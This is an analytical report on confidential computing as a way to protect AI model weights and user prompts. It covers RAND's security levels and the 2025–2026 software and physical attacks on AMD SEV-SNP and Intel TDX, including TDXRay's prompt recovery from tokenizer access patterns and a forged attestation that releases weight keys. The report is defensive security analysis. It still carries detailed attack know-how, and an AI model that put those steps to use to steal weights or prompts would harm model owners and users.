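|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified | Not required |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | None specified | Not required |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | Two | Not required |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Four | Required when available |
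| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight | Required, with specialised hardware for models in public use |

RAND places insiders at SL3, one level below where it asks for confidential computing. It expects strict versions of ordinary controls to stop most insiders. A company at SL3 keeps the weights on machines it shares with no other organisation, and even authorised staff can use the weights only through restricted software. At most 20 people may make copies, and each copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive.

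Among other restrictions, RAND suggests limiting how much data can leave the server. If each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month and the weights fill one terabyte, a single dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to remove them, and fifty working together would need 20 months. RAND warns that a thief could settle for a compressed copy, and suggests assuming that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller. Fifty colluding researchers could then finish in two months, so the limit needs a wide margin. The same limit applies to an outsider who has used a zero-day to take over a researcher's account.

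At SL4 the hardware limits all continuous outgoing traffic, for example with low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests a yearly total of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. For one terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 400 tokens a second at four bytes per token, which a busy chat service could exceed. Some of the experts thought this measure would be extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

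### What the top two levels ask of hardware isolation

RAND's conditions for a trusted execution environment (TEE) apply from security level 4 (SL4) upward. The TEE must have protection against physical attacks, and RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs did not yet meet this condition. The key to the weights must stay inside the TEE, and the audited code running there may output the model's answers but never the weights or the key.

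RAND also wants source-code audits of all the hardware involved, and it named GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap. It doubts shared infrastructure as strongly as ANSSI does. To meet SL4, a cloud service must give the customer's machines at least their own room, and RAND suspects that no provider's standard service would qualify.

At SL4 and SL5, RAND requires several independent layers of security rather than relying on any one technology, because it assumes that attackers at these levels have numerous zero-days and that some layers will fail. A layer counts as independent if the security team expects it to hold even after every other layer has failed. A confidential virtual machine and the confidential GPU attached to it count as one layer, because an attacker who takes over the virtual machine also controls the GPU. The owner of a dangerous model who uses both would need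 three more layers at SL4 and seven more at SL5.

At SL5, RAND recommends a new kind of device for models that the public uses. Banks and certificate authorities already protect their keys with hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that use a key without revealing it. The equivalent for AI would hold the weights, run the model, allow limited further training and have no function that outputs the weights. The hardware would enforce these limits, so even correctly signed software could not lift them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

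SL5 also requires a team that works only on finding new zero-days and other flaws in the systems around the weights, much as Google's Project Zero does for software in general. Hardware isolation cannot replace this team, since an undiscovered bug in the isolated program or the processor's firmware would defeat the isolation. AI makes these searches easier for both the team and attackers.

RAND's experts agreed less about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although RAND described it in mid-2024 as "not production-ready".

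### Readiness in 2026

Confidential computing is still considered important but unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda that drew on more than 20 specialists, ranked it fourth in importance, after a national strategy to deter the theft of AI, better sharing of information about incidents, and rules for what AI agents may do. A tamper-proof module for weights, much like the device RAND had proposed, came eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that also accounts for how hard the work is and how much others are already doing.

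Gekker and colleagues describe a "substantial" gap between demonstrations and working services. Companies struggle to manage keys at scale, fit attestation into their software release process, and monitor systems they have deliberately made unreadable. After a break-in, investigators may not be able to see inside the protected machine. No common standard exists for checking attestation reports from different makers' chips. Unmitigated Risk cites a survey by the market researcher IDC in which 84% of IT leaders named checking attestation as their top obstacle.

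Large AI companies are nevertheless working on confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into production, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models.

These sources are not independent of one another. Three of the agenda's twelve authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security assessments to AI developers. They disclose this, and outside reviewers checked the paper for bias. Pattern Labs also wrote the 2025 design paper with Anthropic, and one of its staff co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. Several RAND researchers worked on the agenda too. The sources' agreement about hardware isolation is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same conclusion, although the rankings came from the wider panel.

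In 2024 RAND called SL5, the highest security level, impossible for the time being, but it has since become more optimistic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, is the first version of a standard for reaching that level. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built SL5 facilities that companies could build today with proven technology. The design strictly separates the parts of the system, connects them with one-way data links, and uses formal proofs for the most critical components. It also keeps the software fixed, limits outside connections and restricts who may enter. RAND accepts that this makes the facilities unsuitable for general use and recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials.

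RAND's guidance for ordinary companies is less demanding. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, lists AMD's and Intel's technologies and Nitro Enclaves as off-the-shelf options. It also repeats a digital-asset company's description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access. That description is hard to reconcile with RAND's 2024 finding about GPUs, so readers should not treat it as a conclusion RAND has tested.

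Some valuable secrets cannot be protected by any TEE. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to the methods that make models better. These methods exist in documents, code and people's heads, and an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. The chip designs that Linwei Ding copied from Google and the talk in OpenAI's conference room were similar secrets.

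### Replies from the hardware side

Supporters of hardware isolation accept much of this but dispute how far it justifies trusting the operator. They mainly reply that customers cannot check whether an operator is trustworthy, and even the consultants AWS hired could not confirm that Nitro worked as its designers described. An attestation report has gaps, but customers can examine it directly and repeat the check whenever they send a secret.

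Many model owners cannot follow ANSSI's advice to change operator. A developer that installs its model on a customer's own servers cannot choose who runs them. Gekker and colleagues describe another case, in which internet providers run models on equipment close to their users to shorten delays. Without hardware isolation, the developer would have to trust each of these firms or keep its model off their equipment.

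Owning the hardware also leaves a company exposed to its own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to seal its weights from the start of training, so that not even the owner can read them directly. The known insider cases support this concern, since Ding and Nickolas Sharp both stole from their own employers.

On this view, the gaps in cloud attestation are faults in the products that ANSSI saw in 2025. ANSSI notes that customers can close them on bare metal, and NVIDIA began selling a bare-metal version for confidential AI in October 2026. Apple has promised to publish the host software for its service on Google's cloud. Providers can therefore offer more, at least to a customer as large as Apple.

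Unmitigated Risk argues that most deployments are safer with confidential computing than without it, because an attacker who controls the hypervisor needs a much harder method to attack a protected guest. But the blog also concedes ANSSI's central point that the known weaknesses matter most when the attacker is well funded and has privileged access to the servers, the kind of attacker confidential computing exists to stop.

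Both sides would switch the protection on. Whether a customer can also rely on it against the operator depends on three facts that they dispute:

- whether an administrator who controls only the host's software can still extract secrets from a patched and fully attested guest
- whether a dishonest insider could realistically get physical access to the server and tamper with it
- how much an attacker can still steal through flaws in the protected software, or through the people who control that software and its keys

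## Can a malicious host still break in through software?

Supporters of hardware isolation expect flaws in it to be rare and chip makers to fix them before anyone does harm. ANSSI expects more failures, because researchers have kept finding ways around the isolation for a decade. In 2026 researchers published six software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP and one on Intel's TDX, and Google reported five vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX code. Flaws seem to keep appearing, but AMD had sent server makers fixes for four of its six months before they became public.

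In all seven attacks, the attacker already controls the host. None requires an interposer (a small circuit board that physical attackers place between the processor and memory) or a bug in the customer's own software.

### Misleading AMD's secure processor

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, developed four of the attacks, all against AMD's secure processor. This processor sets up the Reverse Map Table of page owners, keeps each guest's settings and signs attestation reports. It reaches memory over the Infinity Fabric, a network inside the chip that also connects the processor cores and attached devices. The host's software configures parts of that network, so the researchers could interfere with the secure processor's messages without changing its program.

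Fabricked was possible because AMD relied on the server's boot firmware to lock Infinity Fabric's settings, although AMD's own threat model treats that firmware as hostile. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that altered firmware could leave the settings open. The attacker could then divert the secure processor's writes, so the ownership table never received its protections. SEV-SNP still reported a normal start. After a guest had passed attestation, the attacker could put it into debug mode and read its memory without the guest noticing. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) traces the flaw to a check missing from the secure processor's firmware.

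Mior reached the same table seven months later through a separate flaw. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the secure processor's writes went to a graphics card the researchers controlled instead of to main memory. They believe the secure processor reads the values back to check them. The check failed because it used a route the attacker had already changed, so the card could return the values the processor expected. Both of the researchers' tests worked with ciphertext hiding switched on, an option that stops the host from reading even the encrypted form of a guest's memory.

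An attack from October 2025 had already corrupted the table during start-up. *RMPocalypse* attributes this to a barrier that covered main memory but not the copies of data in the processor's caches. AMD had three separate failures in the same start-up step in about thirteen months, which suggests a weakness in the design as well as individual mistakes.

In *BreakFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) tricked the chip's secure processor, a trusted component, into misusing its authority, which is known as a confused deputy attack. The secure processor attached its full privileges to every memory operation, including those that did not need them. The researchers redirected some of these operations to change protected settings elsewhere on the chip. AMD (2026) warned in its May bulletin that one of the two underlying flaws might also let an attacker run code on the secure processor.

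*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) attacked the mechanism that keeps copies of the same data consistent. A processor core may hold a new value in its cache while main memory still holds the old one, and the chip normally gives every component the newest value. The hypervisor could change a setting to make the secure processor ignore the caches. The secure processor then read outdated values, and later cache traffic overwrote what it had written. This let the researchers forge a guest's settings, including the one that forbids debugging.

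AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says Staleus depends on precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde report that it succeeded every time on two chips. AMD was assessing a paper with a different title, possibly an earlier version, and the published experiments are better evidence of what an attacker can do.

A forged attestation report could be worse for an AI service than a guest whose memory the host can read, because the attacker would not need to wait for a real guest to load the model. They could run their own program, forge a report identifying it as the approved one, and ask the key service for the key that decrypts the model weights.

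### Faults inside the processor cores

StackWarp exploits the processor core rather than the secure processor. Many server cores run two streams of instructions at once, called hyperthreads, which share some of the core's hardware. Part of that hardware speeds up changes to the stack pointer, the address a program uses to find its temporary data and where to return after each function. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found an undocumented setting that let a host shift the stack pointer of a guest on the neighbouring hyperthread.

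The host in this attack makes the guest's own programs malfunction in ways that reveal secrets, without reading encrypted memory. The Hacker News reports that the researchers recovered a private RSA key from a single faulty signature, got past password checks and ran code in the guest's kernel. *StackWarp* (2026) describes the manipulation as deterministic, meaning it does not depend on luck. The researchers list every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* counts the two oldest server lines as unaffected.

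Skyfall, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, leaks data that the processor leaves in its cache. When a guest failed to start, the processor did not clear the part of the guest's saved state that it had already loaded. According to *SKYFALL*, the hypervisor could then reach this data through the mechanism the chip uses to guess where in the cache a value sits. Skyfall exploits gaps in the defences AMD released after this family of leaks was disclosed in July 2025.

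The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test guest, but only after changing the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker would have to find that moment by stepping through the guest's instructions, which researchers have done in other work. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the leak exists than that stealing a key this way is practical.

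| Attack | Made public in 2026 | What the attacker must control | What failed | Result in tests | Processors | Fix for main server chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | 15 January | Hypervisor and the neighbouring hyperthread | Integrity, then secrecy | Deterministic | EPYC servers from Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Microcode, July 2025 |
| Fabricked | 14 April | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | 100% | Confirmed on Zen 5 | Firmware, 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
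| BreakFAST | 12 May | Hypervisor | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | 100% | Confirmed on EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | Firmware, 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
| Staleus | 9 June | Hypervisor | Secrecy and integrity of a guest that had passed attestation | 100% | Confirmed on EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | Firmware, 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
| Mior | Mid-November | Hypervisor, boot firmware and an attached device | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts | Confirmed on EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Secure-processor firmware, 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
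| Skyfall | Mid-November | Hypervisor | Secrecy | Recovered register contents and a disk key | EPYC servers | Microcode, 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

AMD's severity scores make several of these flaws look minor. AMD gave Staleus 4.0 out of 10, StackWarp 4.6 and Fabricked 5.9, though one of the BreakFAST flaws got 8.5. A flaw scores lower if the attacker needs administrator privileges. That makes sense on an ordinary server, where the administrator can read everything anyway, but confidential computing exists to stop that administrator. AMD also scored Fabricked as causing no loss of secrecy, although the researchers showed that they could read a guest's memory. An operator who fixes the highest-scoring flaws first could easily leave the lower-scoring ones until last.

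### How a host read prompts it could not decrypt

The attack on Intel's TDX concerns AI most directly. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered users' prompts from an unmodified confidential virtual machine. The machine's memory stayed encrypted, but the host could infer the text from which memory locations the guest's software accessed.

The leak comes from the tokenizer, which looks up every word fragment of a prompt in a table. In Llama 3.2, this table has about 128,000 entries. If the doctor's question contains the word "hepatitis", the tokenizer reads the entries for that word's fragments, which differ from the entries for "asthma". The rule that assigns fragments to places in the table is public, so anyone who knows which entries the program read, and in what order, can reconstruct the question.

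Memory encryption hides the contents of each location but not which locations the guest uses. The host still manages the server's memory, and Intel lets it temporarily block a guest's page. If the guest then needs that page, the host receives a signal that reveals which page it was. The guest also shares the processor's caches with the host. Cached data responds differently from uncached data, and the host can use the difference to find out which 64-byte piece of a page the guest has touched. A 4-kilobyte page contains 64 such pieces, so the cache narrows the list of possible fragments much further than the page number does.

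Security researchers call such a leak a side channel. Encryption cannot stop it, because the information leaks through the guest's behaviour, which encryption does not hide. Similarly, a person watching a locked pharmacy through frosted glass could learn a good deal about a patient by seeing which drawers the pharmacist opens.

Hornetz and colleagues combined four signals of this kind in one tool, which runs in the host's kernel and needs no cooperation from the guest. They first tested it on an old implementation of the AES cipher that also relies on tables, and each signal was enough to recover the secret key. They then tried it on prompts for Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, including some that contained credit card and social security numbers. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting tokenizers, reports that the recovered prompts were over 90% similar to the originals across model families,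 so the wrong words would rarely hide a diagnosis.

All three Intel Xeon processors tested, each from a different generation, leaked. The attacker must first find the table in the guest's memory, but the table stays there until the program restarts, so the attacker can use the same location for every later prompt. Confidential GPUs do not prevent this, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything.

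The attack threatens prompts much more than weights. A program that multiplies a full table of weights by its inputs reads the same addresses in the same order whatever the weights are, so the order reveals the model's size and shape but not the weights' values. A model owner could therefore protect its weights with TDX and still leave users' prompts exposed to the host. The experiments used Intel-specific features, and Hornetz and colleagues did not test AMD's chips.

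### Leaks that makers leave to software developers

Intel's threat model excludes side channels of this kind, so TDXRay does not break any promise Intel has made. AMD takes the same position on SNPeek, an open-source toolkit that lets a malicious hypervisor trace side channels on SEV-SNP servers. AMD's February 2026 response, *SNPeek* (2026), classes all the toolkit's techniques as already known, documented and outside the published threat model. AMD adds that its Zen 5 chips have two features that close some of these side channels. One hides ciphertext, and the other hides the counters that record a guest's activity.

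For the rest, AMD advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secret data, and to avoid reading from memory addresses that depend on a secret. Cryptographers have followed these rules for years, but most other software does not. A normal tokenizer, for example, breaks the second rule with every word.

The exclusion is partly practical, because shared caches make processors fast and a maker could not promise that no pattern leaks through them without redesigning them. AMD accepts responsibility when the chip itself directly exposes protected values, as its fix for Skyfall shows. But a customer who reads only that "the host cannot read guest memory" could easily miss the difference between leaked patterns and exposed values.

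An AI company can close this leak itself. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a tokenizer that covers Llama 3.2's whole vocabulary and whose memory accesses look the same for any input. They found the slowdown acceptable because running the model still takes most of the time. They also suggest a monitor inside the guest, since their attack tool causes unusually many page faults and cache misses, but some of the prompt might leak before the monitor raises an alarm. Intel could make the cache distinguish between entries that belong to different encryption keys, but that would remove only some of the four signals and would require new processors.

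The team notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Customers can tell from the guest's measurement whether a service has changed its tokenizer, but only if the company publishes the software behind that measurement. The processor's version number doesn't show the change.

### What Google found in Intel's code

Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module for Google in mid-2025 and published their results in February 2026 as *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*. Intel gave them the source code and guidance, and this time they also had a TDX server to test their ideas on. They used Google's Gemini model to help search for flaws.

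They found one vulnerability that would let a malicious hypervisor take over a protected guest completely. Four others could leak the module's confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

Google had already publicly reviewed TDX 1.0 with Intel, and Microsoft had published a joint review of version 1.5. Other specialists had therefore already searched the code in which Google's team found a flaw that defeated the whole barrier. Version 1.5 supports live migration, which moves a running guest from one server to another, and it lets guests run virtual machines of their own. It has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. Supporters of confidential computing argue that the trusted base is small enough to inspect, but each such feature makes it larger and harder to inspect.

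The review also left out the source code of one component that checks the server's configuration, which Intel did not make available. Swidowski and colleagues call that component undocumented and complex. They excluded leaks through memory access patterns too, although Moghimi also worked on TDXRay. A guest could therefore still reveal its prompts even if Intel's software were fully repaired.

More flaws have followed. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reported on 11 November that Intel and AMD had published over 50 advisories covering more than 200 vulnerabilities. These included critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and some fixes were still pending. Many of the 200 concern AMD's graphics products and are unrelated to confidential computing, so the total is a poor measure of the barrier's strength. In February, AMD (2026) had disclosed flaws that its own and outside auditors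 found, one of them in a debugging interface on the chip. Audits raise the count of known flaws while making the products safer, which is one reason we can't tell from the count alone which of the two predictions is right.

### Has the zero-day problem only moved?

Each of these attacks exploited a flaw in the barrier itself that was a zero-day until somebody reported it. In the summer of 2025, a customer with every update installed was as exposed to BreakFAST as the owner of an ordinary virtual machine was to the KVM flaw. The ETH Zurich team had to reverse-engineer AMD's closed design to find some of the flaws.

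Even so, an outsider who wants the weights must first take over the host, perhaps with a hypervisor zero-day like those that became public this year, and then needs a second flaw that works against the guest. The outsider could use BreakFAST, Staleus or Skyfall immediately after taking over the host, since they need only the hypervisor's privileges. Fabricked and Mior would be harder to use because the outsider would also have to alter the boot firmware. Mior's tests excluded older processors because the researchers had no such machines on which they could change the boot firmware.

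A dishonest administrator has already completed the first step and needs only a flaw in the barrier. Someone who maintains servers may also be able to install altered boot firmware as part of the job. Few administrators could have discovered BreakFAST themselves, but an insider needs far less skill once researchers publish a method, and the Mior and Skyfall teams' websites link to code. The danger from insiders therefore depends heavily on how long servers stay unpatched after publication.

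Only the cloud company can update a server's firmware, so a model owner who rents the machine can't patch the firmware themselves. The owner can still refuse to use a server with outdated firmware by setting a minimum version in the key service's policy.

This minimum-version check should hold even against attacks that forge part of the report. Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior let an attacker misstate which program is running, but they should not give old firmware a newer version's signing key. The check does depend on attackers not learning the secret inside the chip from which the signing keys come. On AMD's third-generation EPYC chips, researchers have extracted that secret with software alone, and anyone who has it can sign a report for any version. A careful model owner might refuse that generation altogether.

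### Testing the reply against the calendar

The patch dates for the first four AMD attacks in the table support the supporters' case. AMD released microcode against StackWarp six months before publication. It delivered fixes for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus to server makers in one round of firmware in November and December 2025, four to six months before each became public. An operator who installed that firmware promptly was safe from all three before most attackers had heard of them.

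Systems are harder to protect before a fix is available. AMD learned of BreakFAST on 26 September 2025 and released fixes for its main server chips 61 to 80 days later, depending on the model, compared with 27 days for the KVM flaw. During those weeks, customers could not refuse vulnerable machines, because no fixed version existed and only people involved in the disclosure knew one was needed.

Mior and Skyfall are a stricter test. The Hacker News reported both on 13 November 2026. AMD dates its first code against them to 12 August, but planned to give server makers the full platform firmware for Skyfall during November and for Mior in December. If AMD keeps to that schedule, server makers will get the Mior firmware 18 to 48 days after the report. They must then build it into updates for their own models, and cloud companies must install those updates and restart the machines. OVHcloud took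 a week just to install the Januscape patch.

The August releases may already be enough. With StackWarp, AMD told operators that either the microcode or the platform firmware was sufficient. If the same holds here, a cloud company that tracks AMD's separate releases could have protected its guests three months before publication, and customers could insist on the August versions today. If operators need the platform firmware, every server waiting for it is exposed to a published attack. Customers must then either accept the risk or stop the service, and stopping might be very hard for a hospital that relies on an AI assistant.

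Customers also need to know which version number to demand, and AMD has not always told them promptly. It added the attestation values for StackWarp on 27 February 2026, six weeks after announcing the flaw. Its bulletin on Staleus lists no value, though on the affected chips the fix came in the same firmware packages as the fix for Fabricked. On AMD's newest servers, the minimum values for StackWarp, Fabricked and BreakFAST apply to three different parts of the attestation report. A key service that checks only one of them would accept a machine still open to the other attacks.

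Attestation lets a diligent customer avoid known flaws if the provider offers repaired machines. Version checks can't help with TDXRay's cache and page signals, because Intel has no repaired version for the customer to require.

### The evidence that is missing

No such attack on a real cloud customer appears to be public. The Mior, Skyfall and other AMD results come from laboratories. Google looked for abuse of the TDX flaws and found none. Its search is the best evidence available that such attacks are rare, but it covers only five flaws and one company's customers. Google also had an interest in the result because it was both the reviewer and the operator.

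The lack of reports from customers is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened, because customers could miss them. A guest cannot detect Fabricked switching it into debug mode after attestation, and a host that uses TDXRay to read prompts does not alter the data. The theft of model weights might be discovered only if somebody used or sold them, and even then investigators would struggle to prove how the thief got them.

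Cloud companies could improve the evidence by searching their AMD servers for signs of the published attacks, as Google did for TDX, and letting an outside body check the method. They could also publish how long they take to update their servers to each repaired version. If enough customers pooled the version numbers already in their attestation reports, they could measure each provider's delay themselves.

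Researchers usually work on machines they own, where nobody monitors changes to the boot firmware and no colleague has to approve them. Fabricked and Mior may therefore describe what the hardware permits but not what a real insider could do. A direct test would give an independent team an ordinary cloud administrator's access to production servers with every fix installed, and ask it to extract a planted secret from an attested guest.

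Repeated reviews of the same code would provide evidence on the larger disagreement. If a new team searched an unchanged TDX module with better tools and found only minor bugs, supporters could reasonably claim that serious bugs were running out. But Intel and AMD keep adding features, so the code may not stay the same long enough for such a test.

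## Does the insider threat include physical access to the server?

Intel and AMD do not promise to stop somebody who tampers with the hardware of a running server, though a customer worried about dishonest staff would naturally count as insiders the technicians who open servers every day to replace failed parts. The exclusion seemed harmless when such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. Since autumn 2025, researchers have broken into protected memory by fitting an interposer between the processor and a memory module, using equipment costing less than $1,000, and in one case less than €50.

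### What the chip makers exclude

When AMD introduced SEV-SNP in 2020, it excluded attacks on a running machine's memory traffic from its threat model because it considered them very complex and thought they needed extensive resources and access to the server. Research from the same year put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000.

Intel replaced the original SGX memory protection on servers to gain speed. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first released by Intel in March 2021) compares the two versions. Both give the same protection against software attacks. Against hardware attacks, the replacement does not stop an attacker from altering memory or putting old contents back. It keeps data secret only from someone who sees each piece of ciphertext once, not from someone who watches the ciphertext as the data changes.

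Neither company has changed its position since. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) respond to two of the new attacks, and both say that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel declined to issue a CVE number for the first attacks of autumn 2025, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) does the same for the next one. Vulnerability scanners therefore don't flag servers that are open to these attacks.

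Critics think the chip makers have excluded the threat that matters most. The cryptographer Schneier (2025) argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that secure enclaves exist to withstand people with physical access. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025, quotes a security specialist, Moore, who called physical access "the entire point". The article also reports that the chip makers do not state their exclusions prominently, and that more than a dozen other organisations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about the technology.

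Rob Stubbs, a commenter on Schneier's post, defended the makers. He argued that the main benefits of confidential computing are protection from malicious code on the same machine and proof of which code is running. Defending a whole server against physical attack would require the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules.

The makers published their limits, so they have not broken a promise. But Johnson and colleagues open their own paper with cloud companies that want to tell customers "you don't have to trust us". A cloud company also controls who enters the building, so a customer who takes that sentence literally would expect more protection than Intel offers.

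### Two protections that did not scale

The memory encryption in today's servers lacks two properties that the first SGX enclaves had. In the formula given earlier, C = E(K, a, P), the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data. The encryption is therefore deterministic, meaning that writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same ciphertext.

Suppose a medical program stores each patient's test result, positive or negative, at the same memory address. An attacker watching the memory traffic sees only two ciphertexts there. If the attacker already knows one patient's result, the ciphertexts reveal everyone else's. The method works only where few values are possible, so it would recover little from a paragraph of ordinary text. Cryptographic keys are still vulnerable, because signing software often processes a key in small pieces, each with few possible values.

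The missing second property is freshness, an assurance that memory holds the latest value written there. Without it, attackers can replay old ciphertext. AMD's Reverse Map Table stops host software from doing so, but the processor applies that check before a write leaves the chip, so it doesn't stop an interposer on the wires between the processor and memory.

A counter fixes both problems. If n goes up by one with every write to an address, the chip can store

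C = E(K, a, n, P)

together with a short authentication code. A repeated value now looks different each time, and an old ciphertext fails the check because its n is out of date. The difficulty is where to keep the counters. There are far too many to fit inside the processor, and an attacker could replay counters held in ordinary memory along with the data. The original SGX design therefore protected the counters with further counters, in a tree whose top stayed inside the chip.

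Johnson and colleagues explain that each extra level of this tree lets it cover eight times as much memory. One of the attack papers cites growth in protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, a factor of 2,048. That takes four more levels, since three would multiply the memory by only 512. Each level can add another trip to memory before the processor may use a piece of data, and the tree also takes up space. Customers had meanwhile begun to put whole applications into enclaves, so the slowdown would have affected nearly everything they ran. Intel removed the tree, which left only a small delay for the encryption.

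To keep software attackers out without the tree, Intel added the ownership mark on each line of memory and a start-up check for two addresses that lead to the same location. It also encrypted the link between processors in the same server and gave that link counters, because its wires are exposed outside the chips. A link probably needs counters only at its two ends, whereas memory needs one for every line. So Intel's engineers had considered people tapping wires, but left the memory bus less protected because of the overhead.

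### From laboratory attack to second-hand equipment

Four attacks in a year exploited these omissions:

| Attack | Published | Memory | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Stole an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed memory inside SGX enclaves |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Stole attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD guest |
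| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Took control of a TDX guest and forged its own attestation |

WireTap only observed the memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that its builders used second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they had the key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM altered the traffic so that one memory address led to the contents of another. Both attacks worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. In autumn 2025, customers could still hope that the faster DDR5 memory in current machines would be too difficult to attack this way.

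In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues observed DDR5 traffic on current Intel and AMD servers. The attack required control of the host's operating system kernel and a board on one memory channel. From Intel machines with every security update available at the time, they extracted the key a server uses to certify its own attestation keys. Requiring a minimum firmware version, which protects customers against many of the software attacks, does not prevent this one.

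The AMD result undermines two other defences. AMD's newest server chips can hide a guest's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but the interposer reads it from the wires. AMD also recommends constant-time code as a defence against side channels, but such code doesn't stop ciphertext from repeating. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine.

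Protecting only Intel's attestation software would not have been enough either. Chuang and colleagues also took a key directly from an application's enclave on one machine in Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share a master key. Attacking that one machine was enough to expose the master key and, with it, the whole network's confidential data.

### How one stolen key reaches other machines

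Most key services check that a report comes from a genuine, up-to-date chip running the approved program, but they usually don't check which chip it is or who owns it. An attacker can therefore buy a server, update it fully and extract its attestation key at home, away from guards and cameras. With that key, the attacker can sign a false report that the approved inference program is running, and the key service then releases the decryption key for the model's weights.

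The attacker still needs the encrypted weights file, but a dishonest administrator can copy it from the cloud provider's disks without touching the server that runs the model. The machines that the model owner rents may remain physically secure throughout.

The same forgery could expose prompts. If the attacker controls the route a request takes, the doctor's device accepts the forged report and encrypts the question for the attacker's computer. Intel could revoke the compromised server's certificate, but someone would first have to identify the server.

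Compromising the processor also defeats the protection of a confidential GPU, because the customer relies on the processor's report to show that the GPU belongs to the protected guest. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's part of the attestation and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. An application for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model then passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without hardware protection.

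Chuang and colleagues chose blockchain services for their demonstrations partly because many of these networks admit any machine with a valid report, regardless of its location. One such network, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month. A cloud customer is in a better position because the provider knows where its servers are. But a key service with no list of approved machines has the same weakness as an open blockchain network.

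### DDRop and the stricter integrity mode

TEE.fail could read memory but not change it, and it had to slow the memory bus, which a careful operator might notice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a board that runs at full DDR5 speed and drops chosen writes, so the old contents stay in memory and the processor later reads them as current. The $159 covers only parts, for a build of ten boards, and excludes research and assembly labour. The team has released its designs and code, so the next attacker needs less expertise.

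The attacker must control the host's software and have physical access to the server once, for a few minutes, to install the board. The rest of the attack runs in software and doesn't require a bug in the victim's guest. On Intel TDX, the researchers kept Intel's trusted module from clearing a new page table, which let a guest they controlled access any location in the server's memory.

How much the researchers could do then depended on TDX's memory integrity mode. The default, logical integrity mode, relies on the ownership mark. Cryptographic integrity mode adds an authentication code to each line of memory. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers read a victim guest's memory and switched a guest into debug mode only under the default. Each attempt to enable debug mode had a 50% chance of success. After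 a successful attempt, they copied the guest's memory unencrypted and restored the original data, and the guest's attestation status did not change.

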